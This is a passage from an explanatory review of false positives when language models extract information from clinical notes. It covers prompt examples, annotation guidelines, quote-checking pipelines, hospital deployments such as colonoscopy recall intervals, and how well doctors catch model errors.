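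Xi and colleagues also sorted the results by type of error, using the number of examples that worked best for each entity type. For rare diseases, 51% were exact matches, 20% had the wrong boundaries, 15% were unsupported additions and 14% were misses. The main errors were misses for diseases (29%), additions for symptoms (46%), and both additions (33%) and wrong boundaries (31%) for signs. These shares are only a rough guide because they don't fit the exact-match scores. For rare diseases, they imply a precision of about 0.6, but the reported values are close to 0.9.

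### When more examples don't help

Phrases split across a sentence are a hard case for examples. "Arm and elbow pain" contains two findings, and in one of them, "arm pain", the words are not next to each other. *Recognition and linking of discontinuous named entities in healthcare* (Alhassan, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on two datasets with many such phrases. One consists of sentences from physical examinations of children at a Philadelphia hospital, and about 14% of its marked phrases are split. The other consists of research articles about exposure to harmful substances at work.

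The two-example prompt included only unbroken phrases. The four-example prompt included one split phrase, and the six-example prompt included two split phrases of different kinds.

| Dataset | Examples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's examinations | 2 | 0.507 | 0.576 | 0.539 |
| Children's examinations | 4 | 0.523 | 0.602 | 0.559 |
| Children's examinations | 6 | 0.500 | 0.582 | 0.538 |
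| Workplace exposure | 2 | 0.298 | 0.448 | 0.358 |
| Workplace exposure | 4 | 0.297 | 0.522 | 0.378 |
| Workplace exposure | 6 | 0.399 | 0.646 | 0.494 |

On the children's examinations, the six-example prompt produced about 13 fewer correct phrases out of 685 and about 23 more false positives than the four-example prompt. Alhassan and colleagues suggest that the examples of split phrases introduced noise or drew the model away from ordinary phrases. That explanation is doubtful, because the four-example prompt also contained a split phrase and scored highest, and six examples gave the best result on the other dataset. They ran each prompt once, so the drop could be chance. Models trained on the task did far better than either prompt, with F1 scores of 0.78 on the examinations and 0.82 on the articles.

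Examples helped even less with linking findings to terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology. GPT-4.1's F1 was 0.301, 0.299 and 0.303 with two, four and six examples, while the best trained system reached 0.743. A few examples can show the model what an identifier looks like, but it still has to produce the right one for findings that aren't in the examples.

Adding more well-chosen examples to a prompt can raise recall but lower precision. Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, used GPT-5.2 to extract information from 199 synthetic transcripts of nurses' observations into a form with 193 possible fields. Adding the 30 most similar training transcripts to the prompt raised recall from 73.2% to 82.0% and lowered precision from 82.0% to 78.6%. The model extracted about 240 more correct items and 170 more false ones. With examples, the precision of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller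 open model, rose from 72.9% to 77.2% and its recall from 52.8% to 68.2%, partly because the examples reduced formatting mistakes.

### Examples that show a correct "no"

A related task offers some evidence on prompt examples with nothing to find. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, asked models whether a clinical text contained a medical error. Annotators with clinical training had inserted one error, such as a wrong diagnosis, into 475 of the 925 test texts and left the other 450 correct. The prompt examples came from training texts, about 44% of which had no errors, so a typical set of ten included texts with and without errors.

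The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. The false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, is the share of correct texts that the model flagged. Ahmed and colleagues report this rate and the overall accuracy, which together imply the precision and recall.

| Examples in the prompt | False positive rate | Correct texts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | 125 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
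| Ten random ones, the same for every text | 0.244 | 110 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| The ten most similar to each text | 0.211 | 95 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Random examples improved both measures slightly. Choosing similar examples removed another 15 false alarms without changing recall. According to the abstract, random examples raised the false positive rate, but in the results for GPT-4.1 it fell. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the benefit of similar examples partly to the error-free ones, which show the model that a sentence like the one it is checking can be correct. They didn't compare example sets with and without error-free examples, so their results support that explanation only indirectly. Lenz and colleagues also found higher specificity in their urology study, where half the examples were negative, but they didn't isolate the effect of the negative examples either.

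With ten random examples, GPT-5 caught about 96% of the errors in the same texts, but its accuracy was no higher than GPT-4.1's. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 55% of the correct texts. Using similar examples lowered that to 48%, and the model still caught 95% of the errors. A newer model can therefore produce more false positives than an older one, and examples corrected only a small part of the problem.

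### The annotators' rulebook in the prompt

Most annotation projects write guidelines for their annotators, and the whole document can fit in a current model's prompt. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025) tried this with GPT-4o on the NCBI Disease corpus, a set of research abstracts with disease names in four categories. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models on 100 of the abstracts. Both studies counted an answer as correct only if the exact words and the category matched.

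| Model | Short prompt, precision | Short prompt, recall | With guidelines, precision | With guidelines, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The guidelines raised precision more than recall in every model. GPT-5 with a short prompt did only a little better than GPT-4o, although the two studies may have used different abstracts. A stronger model evidently still needs to be told a project's conventions, and it uses them better. In the 2026 study, model versions that reason before answering also followed the guidelines better than versions with little or no reasoning, by 0.04 in F1 for GPT-5 and 0.26 for DeepSeek on this corpus.

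Guidelines helped less where the categories were simpler. On BC5CDR, a set of abstracts with only chemicals and diseases to mark, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.80 with the short prompt and 0.85 with the guidelines. All of these texts are published abstracts, and clinical notes contain more abbreviations and denied findings, so the gains could be larger or smaller there.

In 2026, Kim and colleagues also had the models improve the guidelines. A model labelled ten abstracts, compared its answers with the reference, described its most common type of error and wrote a new rule to prevent it. This needed little labelled data but raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.03. In the 2025 study, a human expert did better with the same kind of error report, using GPT-4o's analysis of its mistakes to revise the guidelines, which brought precision to 0.67 and recall to 0.51.

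### Quoted evidence and second checks

Asking a model for a quotation lets a second step check each answer against the note. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built to find early warning signs of colorectal cancer in patients under 50 at Parkland Health, a public hospital system in Dallas. A clinician labelled 578 notes for six symptoms, such as rectal bleeding and weight loss, and for a family history of the disease. That gave 4,033 yes-or-no decisions, of which 702 were yes.

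The first prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer all seven questions and quote the note to support each yes. A program checked whether each quote appeared in the note, and the same model then judged whether the quote showed that the patient currently had the finding. For each no, the system searched the note for evidence of the finding. Answers that failed a check went to another prompt for correction, for up to five rounds, and any still unsettled went to a person.

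The checks raised precision from 0.764 to 0.849, while recall barely changed, from 0.705 to 0.702. False positives fell from about 153 to about 88, and the system lost only about two correct answers. Most of the improvement came from rectal pain, where precision rose from 0.47 to 0.65, and rectal bleeding, where it rose from 0.80 to 0.94. Only 61 answers (1.5%) needed human review. Hooman and colleagues had compared versions of their first prompt on the same 4,033 decisions, so the final scores may be somewhat high. They also did not test the final prompt without the request for quotations, so the gain reflects the effect of the checks, not of the request itself.

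Checking only that the quoted text appears in the note would have caught few of the errors. Of the 367 answers that failed the first round of checks, 222 failed because the passage didn't support the finding, and only 8 because the quoted text wasn't in the note. In one case, the model answered yes to abdominal pain but accurately quoted a passage about bright red blood from the rectum.

Second passes did much less in other tests. Karim and Uzuner gave GPT-5.2 its own first answer, the transcript and the form, and told it to remove unsupported items and add missing ones. Precision rose by 0.03 percentage points and recall by 0.15. Outside clinical notes, *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) tested a model that decided which research papers belonged in a review. The system sent 22% of the papers back to the model because its first answers seemed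 uncertain, and the model changed none of its decisions. Asking Claude Opus 4.6 twice about diarrhoea in Rett syndrome had also changed almost nothing.

The difference may come from the task set in the second prompt. The colorectal system gave the model one finding and one passage and asked whether the passage supported the finding, while GPT-5.2 had to review its whole answer at once. The two-stage prompt for discharge notes similarly split the work into narrower questions. GPT-5.2 is also a much stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B, so it may have left fewer mistakes that it could recognise.

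Checking what a model has extracted can't reveal what it left out, a point that *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) makes about AI-written notes. In the system it describes, an audit stage removed 9 facts as unsupported, 62 because a note wouldn't normally record them, and 43 as duplicates. A clinician agreed with the audit on all ten facts in a sample, but the audit had kept all ten, so the sample doesn't show whether it catches bad ones.

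### Errors that prompts reduce, leave or worsen

Prompts help most with errors caused by an unstated convention. Guidelines raised GPT-4o's precision on disease names from 0.59 to 0.82 when the score ignored the four categories, so they helped the model decide what counts as a disease name. Similar examples reduced errors caused by local shorthand and standard phrases. Ahmed and colleagues report that models wrongly flagged routine sentences such as "The patient was started on lisinopril" less often after seeing similar sentences in correct texts.

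Category confusion mostly remained. With the guidelines in the prompt, GPT-4o's precision was 0.82 when scoring ignored categories but only 0.57 when it included them, so the model often found the right words and gave them the wrong label. It also still made boundary errors, since precision ignoring categories rose to 0.94 when any overlap with the right phrase counted. Other errors came from annotators' decisions that neither guidelines nor common sense would suggest. For example, the NCBI annotators marked "tumor" as a disease because the medical vocabulary they followed lists it as one, and GPT-4o tended to leave it out.

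Errors in rarely used fields also persisted when the prompt included examples. On the nursing forms, GPT-5.2 wrongly filled in "Secondary diagnosis" 61 times and "Patient identification" 26 times, although the reference used each field only three times. The information was often in the transcript, but the annotators seldom recorded it in those fields. About a quarter of the 608 false positives were formatting errors in identifiers that the reference wrote with a leading zero, as in "03" instead of "3". A line of code can fix these more reliably than a prompt.

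Similar examples also did not help detect errors that require reasoning across several sentences. In the error-detection test, GPT-4.1 detected 62% of the wrong management decisions with random examples and 61% with similar ones.

Some prompt changes recover missed findings but add false positives. Many clinical notes contain a review of systems, a checklist of symptoms that a template may mark as denied by default. Hooman and colleagues added a rule telling the model to trust the doctor's narrative when it conflicts with this list. Recall rose from 0.715 to 0.755, but precision fell from 0.706 to 0.625, with about 28 more correct findings and 109 more false positives. They recovered the lost precision only after adding selected medical literature to the prompt. They also tried to recover missed findings by rechecking answers the model had been uncertain about, which added five correct findings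 and 35 false ones.

New rules can also cause false positives. GPT-5 wrote itself a rule that annotators should mark each condition in a list of features. The rule recovered "microcephaly", "mental retardation" and "short stature" in one abstract, but it produced a false positive in another abstract, in a sentence about a disorder in which copper accumulates in the organs.

Shortening the list of possible labels can also increase false positives. Karim and Uzuner gave GPT-5.2 only the fields that seemed relevant to each transcript, with no examples in the prompt. Recall rose from 73.2% to 83.6%, but precision fell from 82.0% to 69.8%. They suspect that the model treated the shortlist as a checklist and filled in fields on weak evidence. The smaller Llama 4 Scout improved on both measures with the same shortlist, so a prompt that works for one model needs testing on labelled notes before a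 hospital uses it with another.

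## False positives in working hospital systems

Few hospitals have published what happened after they loaded a model's output into live records. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston did so after using GPT-4 Turbo to copy colonoscopy follow-up intervals from old letters into a new record system. The hospital's automatic checks could catch implausible values, but a wrong value in the normal range would go into the patient's chart, where only an attentive doctor could catch it. There is little evidence on how well doctors catch such errors, and most of it comes from other tasks. In one trial, doctors removed most of the unsupported additions from drafted text but missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

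### Colonoscopy intervals for 118,181 patients

After a colonoscopy, a doctor recommends when the patient should come back for the next one. At Beth Israel Deaconess, this recall interval was often recorded only in a letter or a scanned report. The hospital's original plan for moving to the commercial record system Epic would have filled many of the recall fields with a default. In more than 70% of cases, the default was longer than the interval the patient needed. *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow...* (Mohapatra, Porth and colleagues, 2026) describes what the hospital did instead.

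Software first turned the scanned reports into text. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo then read the patient's letter, because letters usually take the pathology results into account, or the procedure report if there was no letter. It returned a number, a unit (months or years) and the type of document. The run took about nine hours and cost about $12,000. At 15 minutes per record, people would have needed about 29,500 hours.

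The team refined the prompt on small sets of notes, including 20 hard cases. They switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo because GPT-4 had extracted an interval of 45 years from a recommendation to return at age 45. Two clinicians then labelled 326 other notes, with almost perfect agreement (kappa 0.985). On these notes, GPT-4 Turbo had a precision of 0.872 (95% confidence interval 0.639 to 0.917) and a recall of 0.917 (0.667 to 0.917).

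Those confidence intervals are far wider than 326 notes should produce. If 87.2% of 326 answers were right, the margin would be about four points either way. The team probably averaged the scores over the different recall intervals, as it did for an earlier macro-F1, so a recall interval found in one or two letters counted as much as a common one. The upper limit of 0.917 is eleven twelfths, the average across twelve categories if the model got one entirely wrong and the rest entirely right. If so, the precision does not mean that 13% of patients received a wrong recall interval, and the true share is probably much smaller.

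A second comparison also points to a lower error rate. The team ran a rule-based program on 21,172 of the patients, and it agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 96.1% of them. When the two differed by more than six months, GPT-4 Turbo was right and the program wrong 95.6% of the time. The published rates imply that GPT-4 Turbo was off by more than six months for about 0.2% of patients, or roughly 250 in the whole cohort. This estimate excludes any mistakes that both tools made.

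### Which errors the checks could catch

In two of the 326 notes, GPT-4 Turbo returned a colonoscopy interval although the letter recommended no colonoscopy. One of these letters listed a repeat endoscopy of the upper gut in two to three years, a liver ultrasound every six months and a clinic visit in three months. The model gave three months as the colonoscopy interval. For the other letter, it gave seven years.

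The team could not read all 118,181 results, so it relied on two automatic checks. It first listed every distinct value in each field, which exposed entries such as "PARSE ERROR". It then compared each interval with the patient's age and looked for intervals under six months or over ten years, and for patients due to return long after screening normally stops. The second check would flag the three-month interval. The team found that such short values typically referred to clinic visits and that very long ones came from reading a calendar year as a number of years.

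The seven-year interval would pass. The other dates in the first letter would also have passed if the model had picked one of them, because two to three years looks like an ordinary recall interval and six months is just inside the limit.

Two invented intervals in 326 notes is a rate of 0.6%, which would mean about 700 patients in the full cohort. With only two cases, the true number could be under 100 or over 2,000. The outlier check found errors in about one record in 10,000, or about a dozen patients. Most of the invented intervals probably went into the new system, unless later changes to the prompt prevented them.

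Each uploaded interval carried a comment that gave the source document and its date and ended with "please confirm", so the last safeguard was the doctor who next opened that part of the chart. Mohapatra and colleagues did not measure how often doctors checked the source, but they describe feedback from primary care doctors as generally positive, apart from a message about a patient whose interval was missing. Wrong intervals are harder to notice than missing ones because the doctor has to open the letter to find them. Still, a few hundred wrong intervals would be a great improvement on a default that was too long for most patients.

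### Errors that matter to an oncologist

Mohapatra and colleagues graded errors by their size in months. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked an oncologist which errors could affect a patient's care. They gave open models the complete breast cancer records of 183 patients from one Finnish region and asked up to 21 questions about each patient, such as which breast had the tumour or whether the patient had drug treatment before surgery. The prompt listed the permitted answers, including "Unknown". The system was a research test and did not influence treatment.

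Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, released in 2024, did best. An automatic grader marked 78 of its 1,664 answers wrong. The oncologist reread all 78 and judged 48 to be clinically significant errors, 15 to be insignificant errors and 15 to be correct. So 2.9% of the answers contained an error that could influence diagnosis or treatment. The study does not separate false positives from other errors.

With about nine questions per patient, a small error rate per question affects a larger share of patients. If the 48 errors fell independently, about 23% of patients would have at least one. The share would be at most 26%, if every error fell on a different patient.

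The team also asked each question in a second wording with the same meaning. In 38 cases, one wording produced a right answer and the other a wrong one. The oncologist's review found a clinically significant error in 16 of these pairs, an insignificant one in 19, and no error in three. The model gave different answers to about 45 questions in all, so both answers were wrong in about seven. Even if all seven were serious, asking every question twice and checking the answers that differed would have missed more than half of the 48 significant errors, because the model gave the same wrong answer to both wordings.

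The 2.9% figure is probably too low for everyday questions. The same oncologist wrote the reference answers twice, two months apart, and the two sets agreed on only 87.4% of 1,927 questions. The team dropped the other 242, which presumably included many of the hardest. The oncologist also did not reread the 1,586 answers that the grader had marked correct, except those that changed with the wording.

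Accuracy also depended on how the model was compressed. Compressing Llama-3.1-70B to 4 bits per weight lowered its accuracy from 95.3% to 92.1%, and compressing it to 8 bits, normally the milder option, lowered it to 65.1%. A hospital therefore can't rely on tests of one version if it installs another.

### Whether reviewers catch added findings

Hospitals usually respond to concerns about errors by promising that a person will review the output. The most direct evidence on whether this works comes from a trial of drafted text, not extraction, posted on medRxiv in October 2026. In *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive discharge documents either assembled from templates or drafted by an open-weight model. Of the 117 cases analysed, 58 had model drafts, and doctors edited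 48 of those before signing.

The doctors removed 18 of the 22 additions (82%) that the record did not support. They corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations (27%) that the model had expanded wrongly. Both samples are small, so the true rates could be from about 60% to 95% for additions and from about 11% to 50% for abbreviations.

False positives in extraction seem to fall between these two kinds of error. Some resemble an unsupported addition, such as a disease inferred from a drug. Others misread real words in the note, as GPT-4 Turbo did with the clinic visit, and a reviewer who finds "3 months" in the letter may not check further. The emergency doctors had also just treated the child, so they knew more about the patient than a research assistant checking labels on a stranger's chart would, although the assistant may have more time.

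Reviewers can do much worse when they trust a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Rating an image is more open to suggestion than checking a date, so these results are probably a worst case for extraction. In the immunotherapy study by Gallifant and colleagues, staff who saw a model's suggestions labelled notes more accurately than staff who did not.

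Showing reviewers the supporting passage saves time but may encourage skimming. *EndoExtract* (2026) describes a tool that extracts data from endometriosis ultrasound reports, highlights the evidence and directs reviewers to the fields that need interpretation. In workshops on the tool, a main concern about adopting it was that users might feel falsely reassured, skim critical fields and miss errors.

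Studies of what doctors change in AI drafts, such as *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, find frequent corrections to names, doses and test details. Doctors can correct only the errors they notice, so counting the rest requires a second, independent check. The result depends heavily on how strict that check is. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had AI models search 565 notes drafted by three commercial AI scribes for errors, and confirmed at least one in 31.3% of the notes. When they changed only the review instruction, from strict to lenient, the share of suspected errors confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

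Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor's preprint in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed errors in about three quarters of the notes that had them, or the automated reviewer may have flagged trivial ones. The two percentages are not enough to tell which.

### Review load by use

The amount of checking depends on precision and on what the hospital does with the output. The table below shows three uses. The first two are invented examples, and the third applies an assumed precision to the Boston cohort. In all three, the assumed time to check one entry is 15 minutes, the same time Mohapatra and colleagues assumed for reading a record by hand.

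| Use | Entries from the model | Precision | False entries | Hours to check all | Entries read per false one found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening 10,000 patients for a rare condition | 670 | 0.27 | 490 | 168 | 1.4 |
| Building a research cohort | 5,000 | 0.75 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 4 |
| Writing a recall interval to each chart | 118,181 | 0.99 | 1,182 | 29,545 | 100 |

The screening row applies the earlier worked example, with its 2% prevalence, to 10,000 patients. The model finds 180 of the 200 real cases and flags 670 charts, most of them false alarms. Reviewing the flagged charts takes 168 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for every chart. Each false positive takes a reviewer 15 minutes and has no further effect if the reviewer rejects it. The 20 missed patients matter more, because staff never read their charts.

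Low precision can still make a screening system fail if reviewers stop paying attention to its flags. *CuraView* (2026) describes a system that flags unsupported statements in discharge summaries. The paper recommends favouring recall for high-stakes checks such as drug doses, and favouring precision to avoid alert fatigue where doctors have little time to review documents.

A research team that only needs to count cases can check a random sample and correct the total. Estimating a precision of 0.75 to within five points takes about 290 charts, or 72 hours instead of 1,250. With only 240 flagged patients, the team might as well check them all. But sampling does not identify every false case, so a team that wants to recruit the patients or study their individual outcomes still has to check each one. Clinicians interviewed for *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), a study of a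 tool for extracting research data from charts, expected that a person would always have to double-check. The study describes labelling even a subset of patients as a major bottleneck.

Teams can reduce review work by checking only the riskiest labels. In the sample from *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, the model missed no true case, and most of its false labels were among the 18 based only on symptoms. A reviewer who read just those 18 texts would raise precision from 0.63 to 0.89. The model's confidence can also help teams choose which labels to check, but only if it matches the model's accuracy. In the Finnish study, two versions of Llama answered about 95% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12 points for Llama-3.1-70B and four for Llama-3.3-70B.

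Writing to the chart has the highest precision in the table and by far the heaviest checking load. A doctor would read 99 correct intervals for each wrong one, which would make the wrong one hard to notice. If checking a linked letter took one minute instead of 15, the total would still be almost 2,000 hours, spread over many doctors and visits. If doctors checked every entry and caught errors at the emergency department trial's rate for unsupported additions, about 215 of the 1,182 wrong intervals would remain. At the trial's rate for abbreviations, about 860 would remain.

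False entries in a chart can also spread. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted unsupported possible diagnoses into notes and had a language model summarise the records. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and found ten cases in which the inserted diagnosis appeared in the new summary, always still worded as possible. The researchers chose the 24 pairs to cover different test conditions, so ten in 24 is not a general rate. The clinician also judged that only 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses lacked support in the record.

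Nolan reports that the false diabetes diagnosis in the London man's record came to light when a nurse questioned it at a routine blood test and he said he wasn't diabetic. An NHS worker told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not notice such an entry.

### What the reports leave open

The Boston and Finnish studies each cover one hospital or region, and neither followed patients to see whether an error harmed anyone. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate, using a model based on earlier research, that replacing the default intervals could prevent up to 6,092 colorectal cancers. They had no comparable estimate of the harm from wrong intervals. A patient wrongly recalled after three months might have an unnecessary procedure, and one wrongly given seven years might return too late. Measuring these harms would require comparing the uploaded intervals with the letters and then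 following the patients for years.

The emergency department trial checked the final records for harm, and reviewers rated no discrepancy as seriously consequential. Only 58 of the cases involved model drafts, so finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

Time savings are also uncertain once people have to review the output. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a randomised pilot at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 eye doctors wrote documents for six simulated patients. Those who edited model drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster on average, though the difference could be due to chance, and they took longer over referral letters. Many extraction studies do not measure time savings. *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, for example, tested 52 cases from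 one institution and did not measure planners' time or treatment delays.
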